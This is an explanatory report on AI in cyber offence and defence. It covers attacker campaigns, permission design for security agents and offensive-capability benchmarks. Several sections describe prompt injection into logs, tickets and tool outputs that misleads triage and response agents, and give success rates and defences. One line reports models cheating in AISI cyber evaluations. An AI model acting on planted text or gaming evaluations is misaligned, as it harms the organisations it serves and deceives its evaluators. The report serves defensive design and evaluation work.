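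The style of the code is good evidence that a model wrote it. It is weaker evidence that a model found the vulnerability, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also thinks models are suited to finding this kind of flaw, because the software ran exactly as written but relied on a wrong assumption about what to trust. Automated scanners mostly search for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such errors, whereas a model can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. A careful human reviewer can do that too. The case therefore suggests that these flaws have become easier to find, but it doesn't show that nobody could find them before.

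Anthropic's 2026 report describes a larger effort of this kind. A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, had Claude agents search security products for vulnerabilities around the clock. The agents studied the software, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

A Russian espionage group's use of AI agents, described in the same report, may be closer to a qualitative change. The agents tested the group's malicious software against security products and rewrote it until none of them detected it. Attackers have always revised their programs after defenders learned to recognise them, but each revision took time and money. If agents can revise the software faster than security companies can respond, this form of defence may no longer slow attackers down. Anthropic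 says this is the case "at least in theory", but does not compare the speed of the two sides.

In August 2026, several news outlets reported an attack that needed no human operator, which would also be new. Dream, an Israeli AI company, had published research on the break-in, which hit government bodies in Asia. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the break-in compromised 85 accounts, exposed more than 2,500 personnel records and spread to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream learned of the operation from an archive of 1,395 files it had recovered.

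John Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), describes how the agents mapped 21 government systems over four days in July, attacked passwords and planned where to go next. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the system also rated its confidence in each finding based on the evidence, which would help with the invented results that had troubled the espionage group a year earlier.

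Accounts differ on how much of the attack people carried out themselves. Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, while Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs calls it a "hybrid approach" in which hackers combined conventional methods with AI agents. At the least, people assembled the system from open-source agents and directed it at Taiwan.

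A company that sells AI can benefit from a dramatic account of the incident, while a ministry responsible for the government's digital security has reason to play it down. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports the ministry's assurance that the agencies had successfully "handled" it. The company and the ministry agree that attackers used AI agents against government bodies in July. That is enough to support the claim about scale, but the public evidence is not strong enough to show that the attack was "fully autonomous".

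### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned business leaders about frontier models. The agencies predict that these models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

The agencies state that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. They do not say which attackers they mean or how much the barriers have fallen, so the warning could refer to any of the three claims.

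The statement has some weight as expert opinion because the leaders of six of these agencies signed it, and the agencies see attacks that private companies do not. But it adds little evidence, because the agencies give no cases or figures and, as CyberScoop points out, cite no classified sources.

The statement is also a poor argument for restriction by itself, because the Five Eyes agencies do not ask developers to withhold models. They tell organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical ones and prepare for break-ins, and they urge defenders to use AI as attackers do. CyberScoop observes that most of this advice has been the same for decades. This fits Anthropic's finding that the attacks are familiar, since the old precautions would still stop many of them.

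### Missing cases and interested witnesses

Most of what the public knows about criminal use of AI comes from the companies that sell it, and they can report only the abuse they catch. Anthropic, for example, can see how people use Claude, but not how they use other companies' models or open-weight ones. Actual abuse is certainly more common than the reports show.

The reported cases are also unrepresentative of abuse in general. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they aren't typical. Its 832 banned accounts are a broader sample. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malicious software. But this percentage covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and would change if Anthropic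 got better at catching another kind of misuse. Such figures aren't enough to work out what fraction of all attacks involve AI, or whether AI has increased the total number of attacks.

Evidence from outside the developers is therefore especially useful. Dream's archive is one example. Trend Micro, a security company, also used leaked conversations to trace how a group broke into six Mexican government bodies around the new year of 2026 with the help of an AI agent. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered three more campaigns. These cases make it unlikely that the pattern results from how Anthropic looks for misuse, although somebody chose to publicise these cases too.

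Many of the people describing the threat also earn money from it. Security vendors sell protection, advisory firms sell guidance, and AI developers sell models to defenders. Their summaries can exaggerate the threat. *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, by the advisory firm Forrester, summarises Anthropic's August 2025 report as showing attacks that AI orchestrates "often without human intervention". Anthropic later wrote that in the data extortion case people were "very much still in the loop".

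When a source benefits from causing alarm, readers have reason to distrust words such as "unprecedented", which Anthropic also uses. They have less reason to distrust specific claims that others can check, such as the number of accounts an attacker compromised. A motive to cause alarm also can't explain RAND's first result, which was not alarming, or the later change in RAND's conclusions.

The most direct evidence on whether restricting models prevents abuse again comes from Anthropic. All the cyber operations in its 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against it. This is what one would expect if restriction works, but attackers also had less opportunity to misuse these models, because they were newer and Anthropic shut off access to them in June after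 the export controls. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would also be missing from the report.

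## The argument that tools and credentials matter more than topic

In the misuse cases above, the damage came when someone used software to act on a victim's computers, for example by trying stolen passwords or copying a database. People who hold the third position therefore think an organisation that deploys a model should worry less about which subjects the model may discuss and more about which tools, credentials, networks and data it can use.

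Proponents start from the fact that security knowledge is widely published and that defenders need it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its coding agent Codex, lists penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis among the defensive tasks whose techniques can also cause harm. A ban on the topic would therefore hurt defenders while keeping little from attackers. Knowledge also does no damage until someone acts on a system, and an agent can act only if it has tools, credentials and a network connection. They conclude that any decision to deploy a model should focus mainly on permissions.

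Government agencies have accepted much of this reasoning for agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other four Five Eyes countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to misleading text, which can make a chatbot's answer wrong but can also lead the model to expose data or change a system if it has credentials or a way to act.

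The argument is much stronger when an honest organisation's agent makes a mistake or is manipulated by an outsider than when the person using the agent is an attacker. An organisation that sets its agent's permissions has a reason to limit them, because it suffers if they are too broad, while an attacker has no such reason.

### Six levels of reach

The table below orders common kinds of access roughly by how much damage a single error could do.

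| Reach | Defensive use | Worst plausible error | Usual limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Explaining an alert, summarising logs that an analyst pastes in | An analyst trusts a wrong summary and overlooks a break-in | The analyst checks the answer against the records |
| Read-only log search | Investigating alerts, reconstructing a break-in | The agent misses an attack, or copies passwords from the logs into its report | An account that can search but not change records, with secrets removed |
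| Code execution in an isolated machine | Studying malicious software, reproducing a flaw, testing a fix | The code escapes and reaches other systems | No access to the internet or to systems in use, and regular tests of the isolation |
| Containment actions | Disconnecting an infected computer, disabling a stolen account | The agent shuts down a service that people depend on | A short list of permitted actions and approval by a person |
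| Administrator credentials | Removing an intruder and restoring systems across a network | An attacker takes over the network through the agent | Credentials that soon expire, approval of irreversible steps, no power to alter logs |
| Exploit building against live targets | Penetration testing | The agent damages the target or attacks a system outside the authorised scope | Network rules that enforce the scope, vetted users and close supervision |

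The order is only approximate. An agent that searches logs full of customer data may be more dangerous than one that runs code on an empty machine. Permissions can also be riskier together than apart. An agent that can read passwords in a log can leak them to an outsider only if it can also send data out.

Reach is also different from autonomy, which Lazer and colleagues rank on their five-level scale. An agent that can only read logs could plan its own work for days, and a very simple one could delete a database if it had an administrator's password. A team can therefore give an agent a lot of freedom in how it investigates without giving it much power to change things.

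One way to do this is to deny the model direct access to the system it is investigating. In AIDA, the triage system described in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, only one component accesses the SIEM, and it contains no language model. The model submits a structured request, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the records. Even a badly misled model can then only request the wrong records and misinterpret them.

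### One planted text, several outcomes

In a hypothetical case, an attacker probes a company's web server with requests that include text meant for the language model agent that triages the company's alerts. The server logs every request, so the attacker needs no password to get the text into the logs. The agent reads the text and is misled. The consequences depend on what the agent can do.

If the model can only produce text, an attacker who plants misleading text in the logs can make it write a wrong note. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often this happens with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In each test, they added misleading text to all 120 log entries that recorded attacks. Blunt commands to ignore previous instructions never got the model to label an attack harmless, but text that falsely claimed authority did so for 68% of the attacks.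 Marking the log fields as untrusted data reduced that figure to 15%.

Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's formatting produced a misleading summary in 96% of cases without any defence and in 38% with the defence that worked best on average. These summaries mostly left out the attack or played it down rather than explicitly calling it harmless, so a check that only looks for false "benign" verdicts would miss nearly all of them. An analyst who reads the original records could still catch the mistake.

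Giving the agent permission to search the logs may help in this case, because it can then compare the planted claim with other records. This is one reason not to treat reach purely as a source of risk.

If the agent can also close alerts, the analyst may never see the attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied this in a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks. It removed more attacks when attackers put cover stories into the fields they controlled. Letting the model close only low-risk alerts, and only when it was very confident, recovered about a third of the lost attacks, but attackers who adapted their stories could still succeed.

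Canale got better results by deciding in advance which alerts the model could judge. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so 80% of the attacks that the system detected reached a person whatever the model concluded. Google's Gemini 4 judged 25 other attacks and dismissed none, including seven in which an adaptive attacker tried to mislead it. With so few attacks, the true dismissal rate could still be about 11% overall and 35% for the targeted attacks, and the model dismissed four attacks in three further simulations. The result still supports the argument from reach, because Canale limited the model's authority without changing its knowledge of security.

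If the agent has permission to take containment actions, the planted text could lead it to cause an outage, for example by blocking the address of the company's own payment server. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a response agent that limits this danger. Their model can't write commands. It chooses an action from a short list, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user, and names a target. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right format and then fills in a prepared command.

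The researchers gave this agent 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and it proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct. One named the wrong target, in a format the software would have rejected. In the other four, the agent proposed blocking the attacker's address when it should have disabled a stolen account, which would have left the attacker free to return from another address. None took effect, because a person had to approve each one.

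That approval matters because a format check can't distinguish an attacker's address from the payment server's. The list of actions prevents the agent from inventing a destructive command, but it doesn't ensure that the agent picks the right action or target.

Koutidis and colleagues also added a layer that screens log text before the model reads it. The model alone recognised 25.0% of 200 planted texts. Adding the screening raised this to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The researchers built the planted texts from public collections of harmful requests, which probably stand out more in a log than a plausible lie about routine maintenance. The screening also raised the typical processing time from 0.3 seconds to 14. A faster version that used a smaller model as a first filter caught only 58%.

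An agent with administrator credentials could cause a breach by acting on the same planted text, for example by opening the network to the attacker. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading monitoring data led IT agents to compromise the computer clusters they managed. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks without harming their normal work.

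Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, compared several defences for agents that can change a network's configuration. They tested three small open-weight models, each on 80 scenarios with planted text in tickets, alerts or logs, for a total of 240 attempts. The tools were imitations, so nothing real changed. The results were:

| Defence | Attempts that ended in an unsafe action |
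| --- | --- |
| None | 82.5% |
| Warning the model about untrusted text | 25.6% |
| Having the model review its proposed action without seeing the planted text | 10.0% |
| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.0% |
| Checking a separate approval record before any change | 0% |

The last defence works because an attacker can plant text claiming that a manager approved a change, but that text can't create an entry in the company's approval system. The zero therefore follows largely from the design, and it would no longer hold if the attacker could alter the approval records. Such a check is attractive because it works equally well however easily the model is misled. The effectiveness of warnings depended heavily on the model. With the same warning, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 3.75% of attempts and Qwen2.5-7B in 63.75%.

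Penetration testing adds another danger because the agent connects to untrusted machines. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that servers under test could take over the agents testing them, which put the testers' own systems at risk.

Most of these experiments used small or old models, and newer ones resist planted instructions much better. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in simulated offices and banks. Planted instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts, but planted false data succeeded in 49.1%. A filter designed to detect injected instructions caught none of the 108 false-data attacks.

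A triage agent can learn to ignore commands in a log, but it must still draw conclusions from the log's contents, some of which an attacker wrote. Better training can reduce the number of wrong conclusions, and restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage each one can do.

Tests of security agents should therefore record what the agent does as well as what it writes. *OpenSec* (2026), a test environment for incident response, scores only containment actions that the agent carries out. It deducts points when an agent contains the wrong thing, and more when planted text gets it to misbehave. But it doesn't deduct points for leaving an attacker alone, so a team relying on the total score could choose an agent that is safe mainly because it does too little.

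### Setting the permissions

Organisations often give agents broad access because it saves time, even though least privilege is a familiar principle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A filter for security topics might let this request through because it contains no dangerous knowledge, but an agent without write access to the logs could not have carried it out.

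The agencies advise preventing agents from changing logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. This is especially important in incident response, because investigators need the logs to find out what both the intruder and the agent did.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent keeps its permissions. A team might let an agent disconnect one laptop for the next ten minutes, rather than give it a permanent administrator account. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, with extra ones issued only when a high-impact step requires them. They also want systems to check authorisation at every request, since a permission that was appropriate when the agent started may no longer be. These measures make a stolen credential less useful, but they don't stop planted text from misdirecting the agent while its credential is still valid.

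Human approval can stop such an attack if the person notices it. The agencies say that people should approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, because if the agent decides when to ask, an attacker could trick the agent into not asking. Approval is weaker if the person sees only the agent's summary, since the text that misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. A person who approves hundreds of sensible requests a day may also stop reading them closely.

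OpenAI's answer to this last problem is to have a second agent review many of the requests. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer examines an action only when Codex asks to go beyond its existing limits, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file outside its working folder. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row end Codex's current turn. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, particularly when someone is trying to deceive it, and calls the feature "not a deterministic security guarantee". The reviewer also can't make up for limits that are too loose, because it never sees the actions they allow.

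OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own practice, in which a reviewing agent can approve even high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation. Whether that meets the agencies' standard depends on how specific the authorisation is. Permission to "fix the server" is much less specific than permission to delete one named file.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) recommends several of these measures together to security teams that use its less restricted models. It advises them to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test the isolation regularly. It also tells them to monitor what the agent does and to specify which systems and actions they have authorised. OpenAI also urges customers to stop running Codex with full access and to use automatic review instead.

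OpenAI recommends using permission profiles to enforce the authorised scope. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines a profile as a named set of rules about which files an agent's commands can read or change and which internet addresses they can contact. One built-in profile only allows reading, another also allows changes within the working folder, and a third removes the restrictions. A team investigating a break-in could write its own profile that lets the agent read a copy of the logs, save its report in one folder and contact nothing except the SIEM. An administrator can prevent employees from choosing a broader profile.

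A written instruction to stay within scope works only if the model follows it, while a profile blocks an out-of-scope command even if the model tries to run it. But a profile covers only commands on the computer where the agent runs. If the agent has a password for the SIEM, that account's rights determine what the agent can do there, and the team has to limit them separately.

### When the text is the weapon

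A working exploit is text, so a model with no tools could write one, and a person could copy it to another computer and run it. This weakens the argument from reach, which depends on a clear difference between producing text and acting. In the Google case described earlier, a model probably wrote the exploit and the criminals planned to use it themselves, so taking away the model's network access would have made no difference.

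OpenAI's own policy reflects this problem. The company tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them, and only 2.0% for approved defenders who use it without the separate safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group for authorised security testing, completed 95.0%. OpenAI could have given everyone GPT-5.6-Cyber and restricted only its tools, so its decision not to suggests that it doesn't think permissions are enough.

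Supporters of the argument can reply that a first draft of an exploit often fails. Somebody has to run it against a copy of the software, see what went wrong and revise it, perhaps many times. An agent that can do this helps an attacker much more than a chatbot that writes one draft does. This is why supporters of the third position count exploit-building workflows as a form of reach, alongside tools and credentials.

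The reply is reasonable, but it concedes part of the original argument. An isolated machine keeps the agent from damaging other systems while it works, but the finished exploit can still do harm because the user can take it away. A developer has to look at what the model is producing to distinguish testing a security update from building a weapon, as Linder and colleagues propose, and that output can matter as much as the systems the model can access. The subject of the conversation is still a poor guide, since explaining a flaw and exploiting it concern the same topic.

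Better models also weaken the reply. The fewer attempts a model needs, the less it matters whether it can test its work.

### Users who build their own harness

A developer can limit the tools in its own products, but many customers connect a model to software they wrote themselves. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 did this with freely available penetration testing tools. The developer sees the requests and the results that the customer's software sends back, but often can't tell whether they come from a test laboratory or a hospital.

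Product settings have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs with network access off by default, which protects a careless user. Users can choose full access unless an administrator has forbidden it, but an attacker working alone also controls the administrator's settings. With an open-weight model, the attacker also decides whether there is any monitoring.

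Limiting an agent's permissions can't replace decisions about who gets a model. A bank can limit what its triage agent does on the bank's network, but it has no control over an agent that a criminal runs elsewhere. If the criminal uses a developer's model, the developer has some influence over that agent through refusing requests, monitoring tool use or vetting customers.

This objection doesn't affect the argument as advice to defenders. Whatever developers decide, a company that connects an agent to its own systems still has to choose the agent's permissions. Even if a model refuses every harmful request from its users, planted text can make it act against the company.

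### What narrow permissions cost

Limiting what an agent can do can also remove much of the reason for using it. In the experiment by Shayoni and colleagues, blocking all configuration changes prevented most attacks but also stopped every legitimate, approved change. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their short list of actions favours containment. Their agent can block an address or disable a user, but it can't install a missing update or restore an earlier configuration unless the team adds those actions or has a person approve them. In Canale's system, sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts protects against the model's mistakes but saves the analysts no work on those alerts.

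The greatest drawback may be delay. If an intruder starts encrypting files at three in the morning, an agent that has to wait for someone to wake up gives the intruder more time. Raieste and colleagues want defenders to work at machine speed for this kind of reason.

The agencies' advice is hard to reconcile with that aim. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most containment actions, and perhaps even searches of logs that contain personal data. A month later, the Five Eyes agencies urged defenders to use AI as attackers do. An organisation can follow both when it uses AI to draft reports or check its own code, but not easily when it wants an agent to stop an attack in progress.

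Crude limits on agents block some legitimate work unnecessarily. When Shayoni and colleagues had software check for a valid approval record instead of blocking all changes, the agents could make every approved change and no unsafe ones. This suits planned maintenance, where someone has approved the work in advance, but in an emergency there may be no approval record.

A team can partly solve this by approving some emergency actions before it needs them. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether people can reverse them. A hospital could let its agent disconnect an office laptop at any hour, because a false alarm would inconvenience one person until morning. But it could require a doctor or engineer on duty to approve disconnecting a computer that monitors patients. The command might be identical in both cases, so the permission has to depend on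 the machine as well as the action.

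## What automated penetration testing shows about models and their tools

The effect of limiting an agent's access depends on what the agent needs to break into a network. Withholding rare tools or stolen passwords will stop an agent that needs them, but there is much less to withhold if a capable model can manage with an ordinary computer and a network connection. Automated penetration testing, in which software carries out part or all of an authorised attack, offers some of the best public evidence on what agents need. Researchers have run different models against the same targets, and the same model in different harnesses.

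Penetration testing is also a clear example of one capability serving both defenders and attackers, because a criminal does much the same as a tester, but without the owner's permission and without reporting the results. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a penetration test into five phases. The tester gathers information about the target, scans it for machines and services, works out which of them have vulnerabilities, exploits some of these to get in, and then sees how far that access goes and reports to the owner.

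### PentestGPT and the models of 2023

The models of 2023 could only produce text, so Deng and colleagues had professional testers carry out whatever the model suggested, including its mistakes, and report the results back to it. They tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines. GPT-4 did best, breaking into four of the seven easy machines and one of the four medium ones. No model broke into either of the two hard ones.

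The researchers had also divided the 13 tests into 182 smaller tasks, and GPT-4 completed 52% of these. It could often do a single step but had trouble connecting several. Models failed most often because they lost track of earlier findings, since a long test contained more text than they could take in at once. They also kept working on whatever they had tried last, when an experienced tester would have moved on, and sometimes invented tools that did not exist.

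In response, Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT, which split the work into three parts. Each part had its own conversation with a model, so no single conversation had to hold everything. The reasoning part kept a tree of finished and unfinished tasks and chose the next task. The generation part turned that task into detailed instructions. The parsing part condensed long tool outputs and web pages to their important findings.

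PentestGPT completed 58.6% more of the small tasks than GPT-4 did on its own, which is early evidence of how much a harness can add. It also solved four of ten current challenges on a training platform, for a total of $131.50. But a person still had to carry out every step, and Deng and colleagues considered a fully automated system out of reach. Other researchers soon automated more of the process. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) lists several successors, including HackSynth, an agent in which one part writes commands and another summarises the results.

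### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Practice machines are made to be broken into, so success on them is weak evidence of how an agent would do on a working network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals to look for vulnerabilities in a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave several AI agents the same task and the same kind of computer to work from. They asked the professionals for at least ten hours of work and counted only the agents' first ten hours. They awarded points for each vulnerability based on its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

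The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that plans the test and assigns tasks to as many sub-agents as it needs. Another component checks that each reported vulnerability is real. To run for many hours, ARTEMIS regularly summarises its progress, clears its working memory and continues from the summary. The better of its two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

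| Tester | Model | Reports submitted | Valid | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best professional | None | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Several, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, a simpler research agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

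The three GPT-5 rows show the effect of the harness. The same model scored 19.4 in CyAgent, 38.6 in Codex and 53.2 in ARTEMIS. Some of the difference comes from how long each harness kept working, since Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours.

The choice of model mattered too, but mostly in the better harness. In CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only four points more than GPT-5, while in ARTEMIS the mixture of models scored 42 points more than GPT-5 alone. The two comparisons don't involve exactly the same models, but they suggest that a weak harness can hide differences between models. A developer that tests a new model in a weak harness may therefore underestimate what attackers could do with it.

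The harness made little difference on short, self-contained puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench set in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS adds planning and record-keeping rather than knowledge, so it helps most when the work is long and spread over many machines. The harness also affected whether a model would do the work. Claude Code refused the university task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals, even though one version used the same Claude model.

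The ranking is fragile because each version of ARTEMIS had only one trial, and the better version finished 5.2 points ahead of the next professional, less than the eight points given for the severity of a single critical vulnerability. It also submitted more false reports than most of the professionals and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen. A member of the university's IT staff watched the logs during the agents' runs to catch accidents, not to keep the agents out.

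For defenders, the most useful finding may be how little the professionals' results overlapped. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most of them found the same two, but usually only one or two people found each of the others. An owner who hires one tester will miss a lot, and cheap agents make repeated testing affordable. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The researchers worked with the university to fix what the testers found, and published ARTEMIS so that other defenders could use it, although attackers can download it too.

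### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which it can reset and reuse for each new model. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network where the institute deliberately left a way in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in 6, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system.

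A planted weakness makes a test easier to design, but it also guarantees that there is something to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted weakness. Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

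Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate groups of systems, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. Each model started with a computer on the network but no login details for the company. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the research systems. The results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested were:

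| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6 Astra's total excludes a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

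Besides running known tools, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. OpenAI assigns that level to a model that can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

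Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company of the same design, for several reasons. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. It had also disabled a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Most importantly, the security software ran automatically, but no SOC investigated its warnings and no person or AI responded to break-ins. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, a long time for an attack to go unnoticed in a company with staff working overnight. The test can't show whether an attentive security team would have caught the models, because AISI did not measure how well they could avoid detection.

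An error in the range's router also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could connect to protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into any of the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold inside. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-configured network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside.

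None of this explains why the two Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same undefended range. The difference most likely comes from the models themselves, though AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. The stronger models might also do better with an improved harness or a person guiding them, so AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

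These results are hard to generalise, mainly because all the runs took place on one network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is reliable there but not how many other networks it could take over. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, employees or forgotten old systems of the kind that accumulate in real organisations. A real network would give an attacker more to search through but also more weaknesses to find.

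The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice that IT teams expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. Both measures make sense given what the range left untested. Exposing fewer systems makes it harder to gain the foothold that the models received by mistake, and faster updates remove known vulnerabilities that an attacker could otherwise use.

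### Exploits for real products

A cyber range combines many skills in one result, while ExploitGym, a benchmark from May 2026, tests only the step from a known vulnerability to a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks made from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages) and in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Every task comes with standard instructions and a check that the exploit works. Such checks matter, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

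ExploitGym also lets researchers switch a target's defences on and off. They can measure how much a particular defence contributes by giving a model the same vulnerability with and without it, which they couldn't do from a single attack on a whole network.

GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch. It scored 100% on a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so the company assembled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on these. Prior exposure may account for much of the drop, though the newer vulnerabilities could also be harder. Either way, a model that can exploit more than a third of recent serious browser flaws is a problem for anyone slow to install updates. OpenAI obtained the results with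 the access it gives approved defenders, so they don't apply to the ordinary product.

Finding an unknown vulnerability is usually harder than exploiting a published one. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, measures this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current commercial and open-source products. Irregular gives the model a goal that it can verify and plants no weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rates by expected difficulty were:

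| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's predictions of these difficulties do not fit the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The difficulty labels are therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to solving the elite challenges.

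While working on the challenges, GPT-6 Astra discovered several zero-days, which Irregular is reporting to the products' makers. One affected a widely used database system and let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the layer that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. To take over a browser with its normal settings, an attacker would need a second vulnerability to get past this layer.

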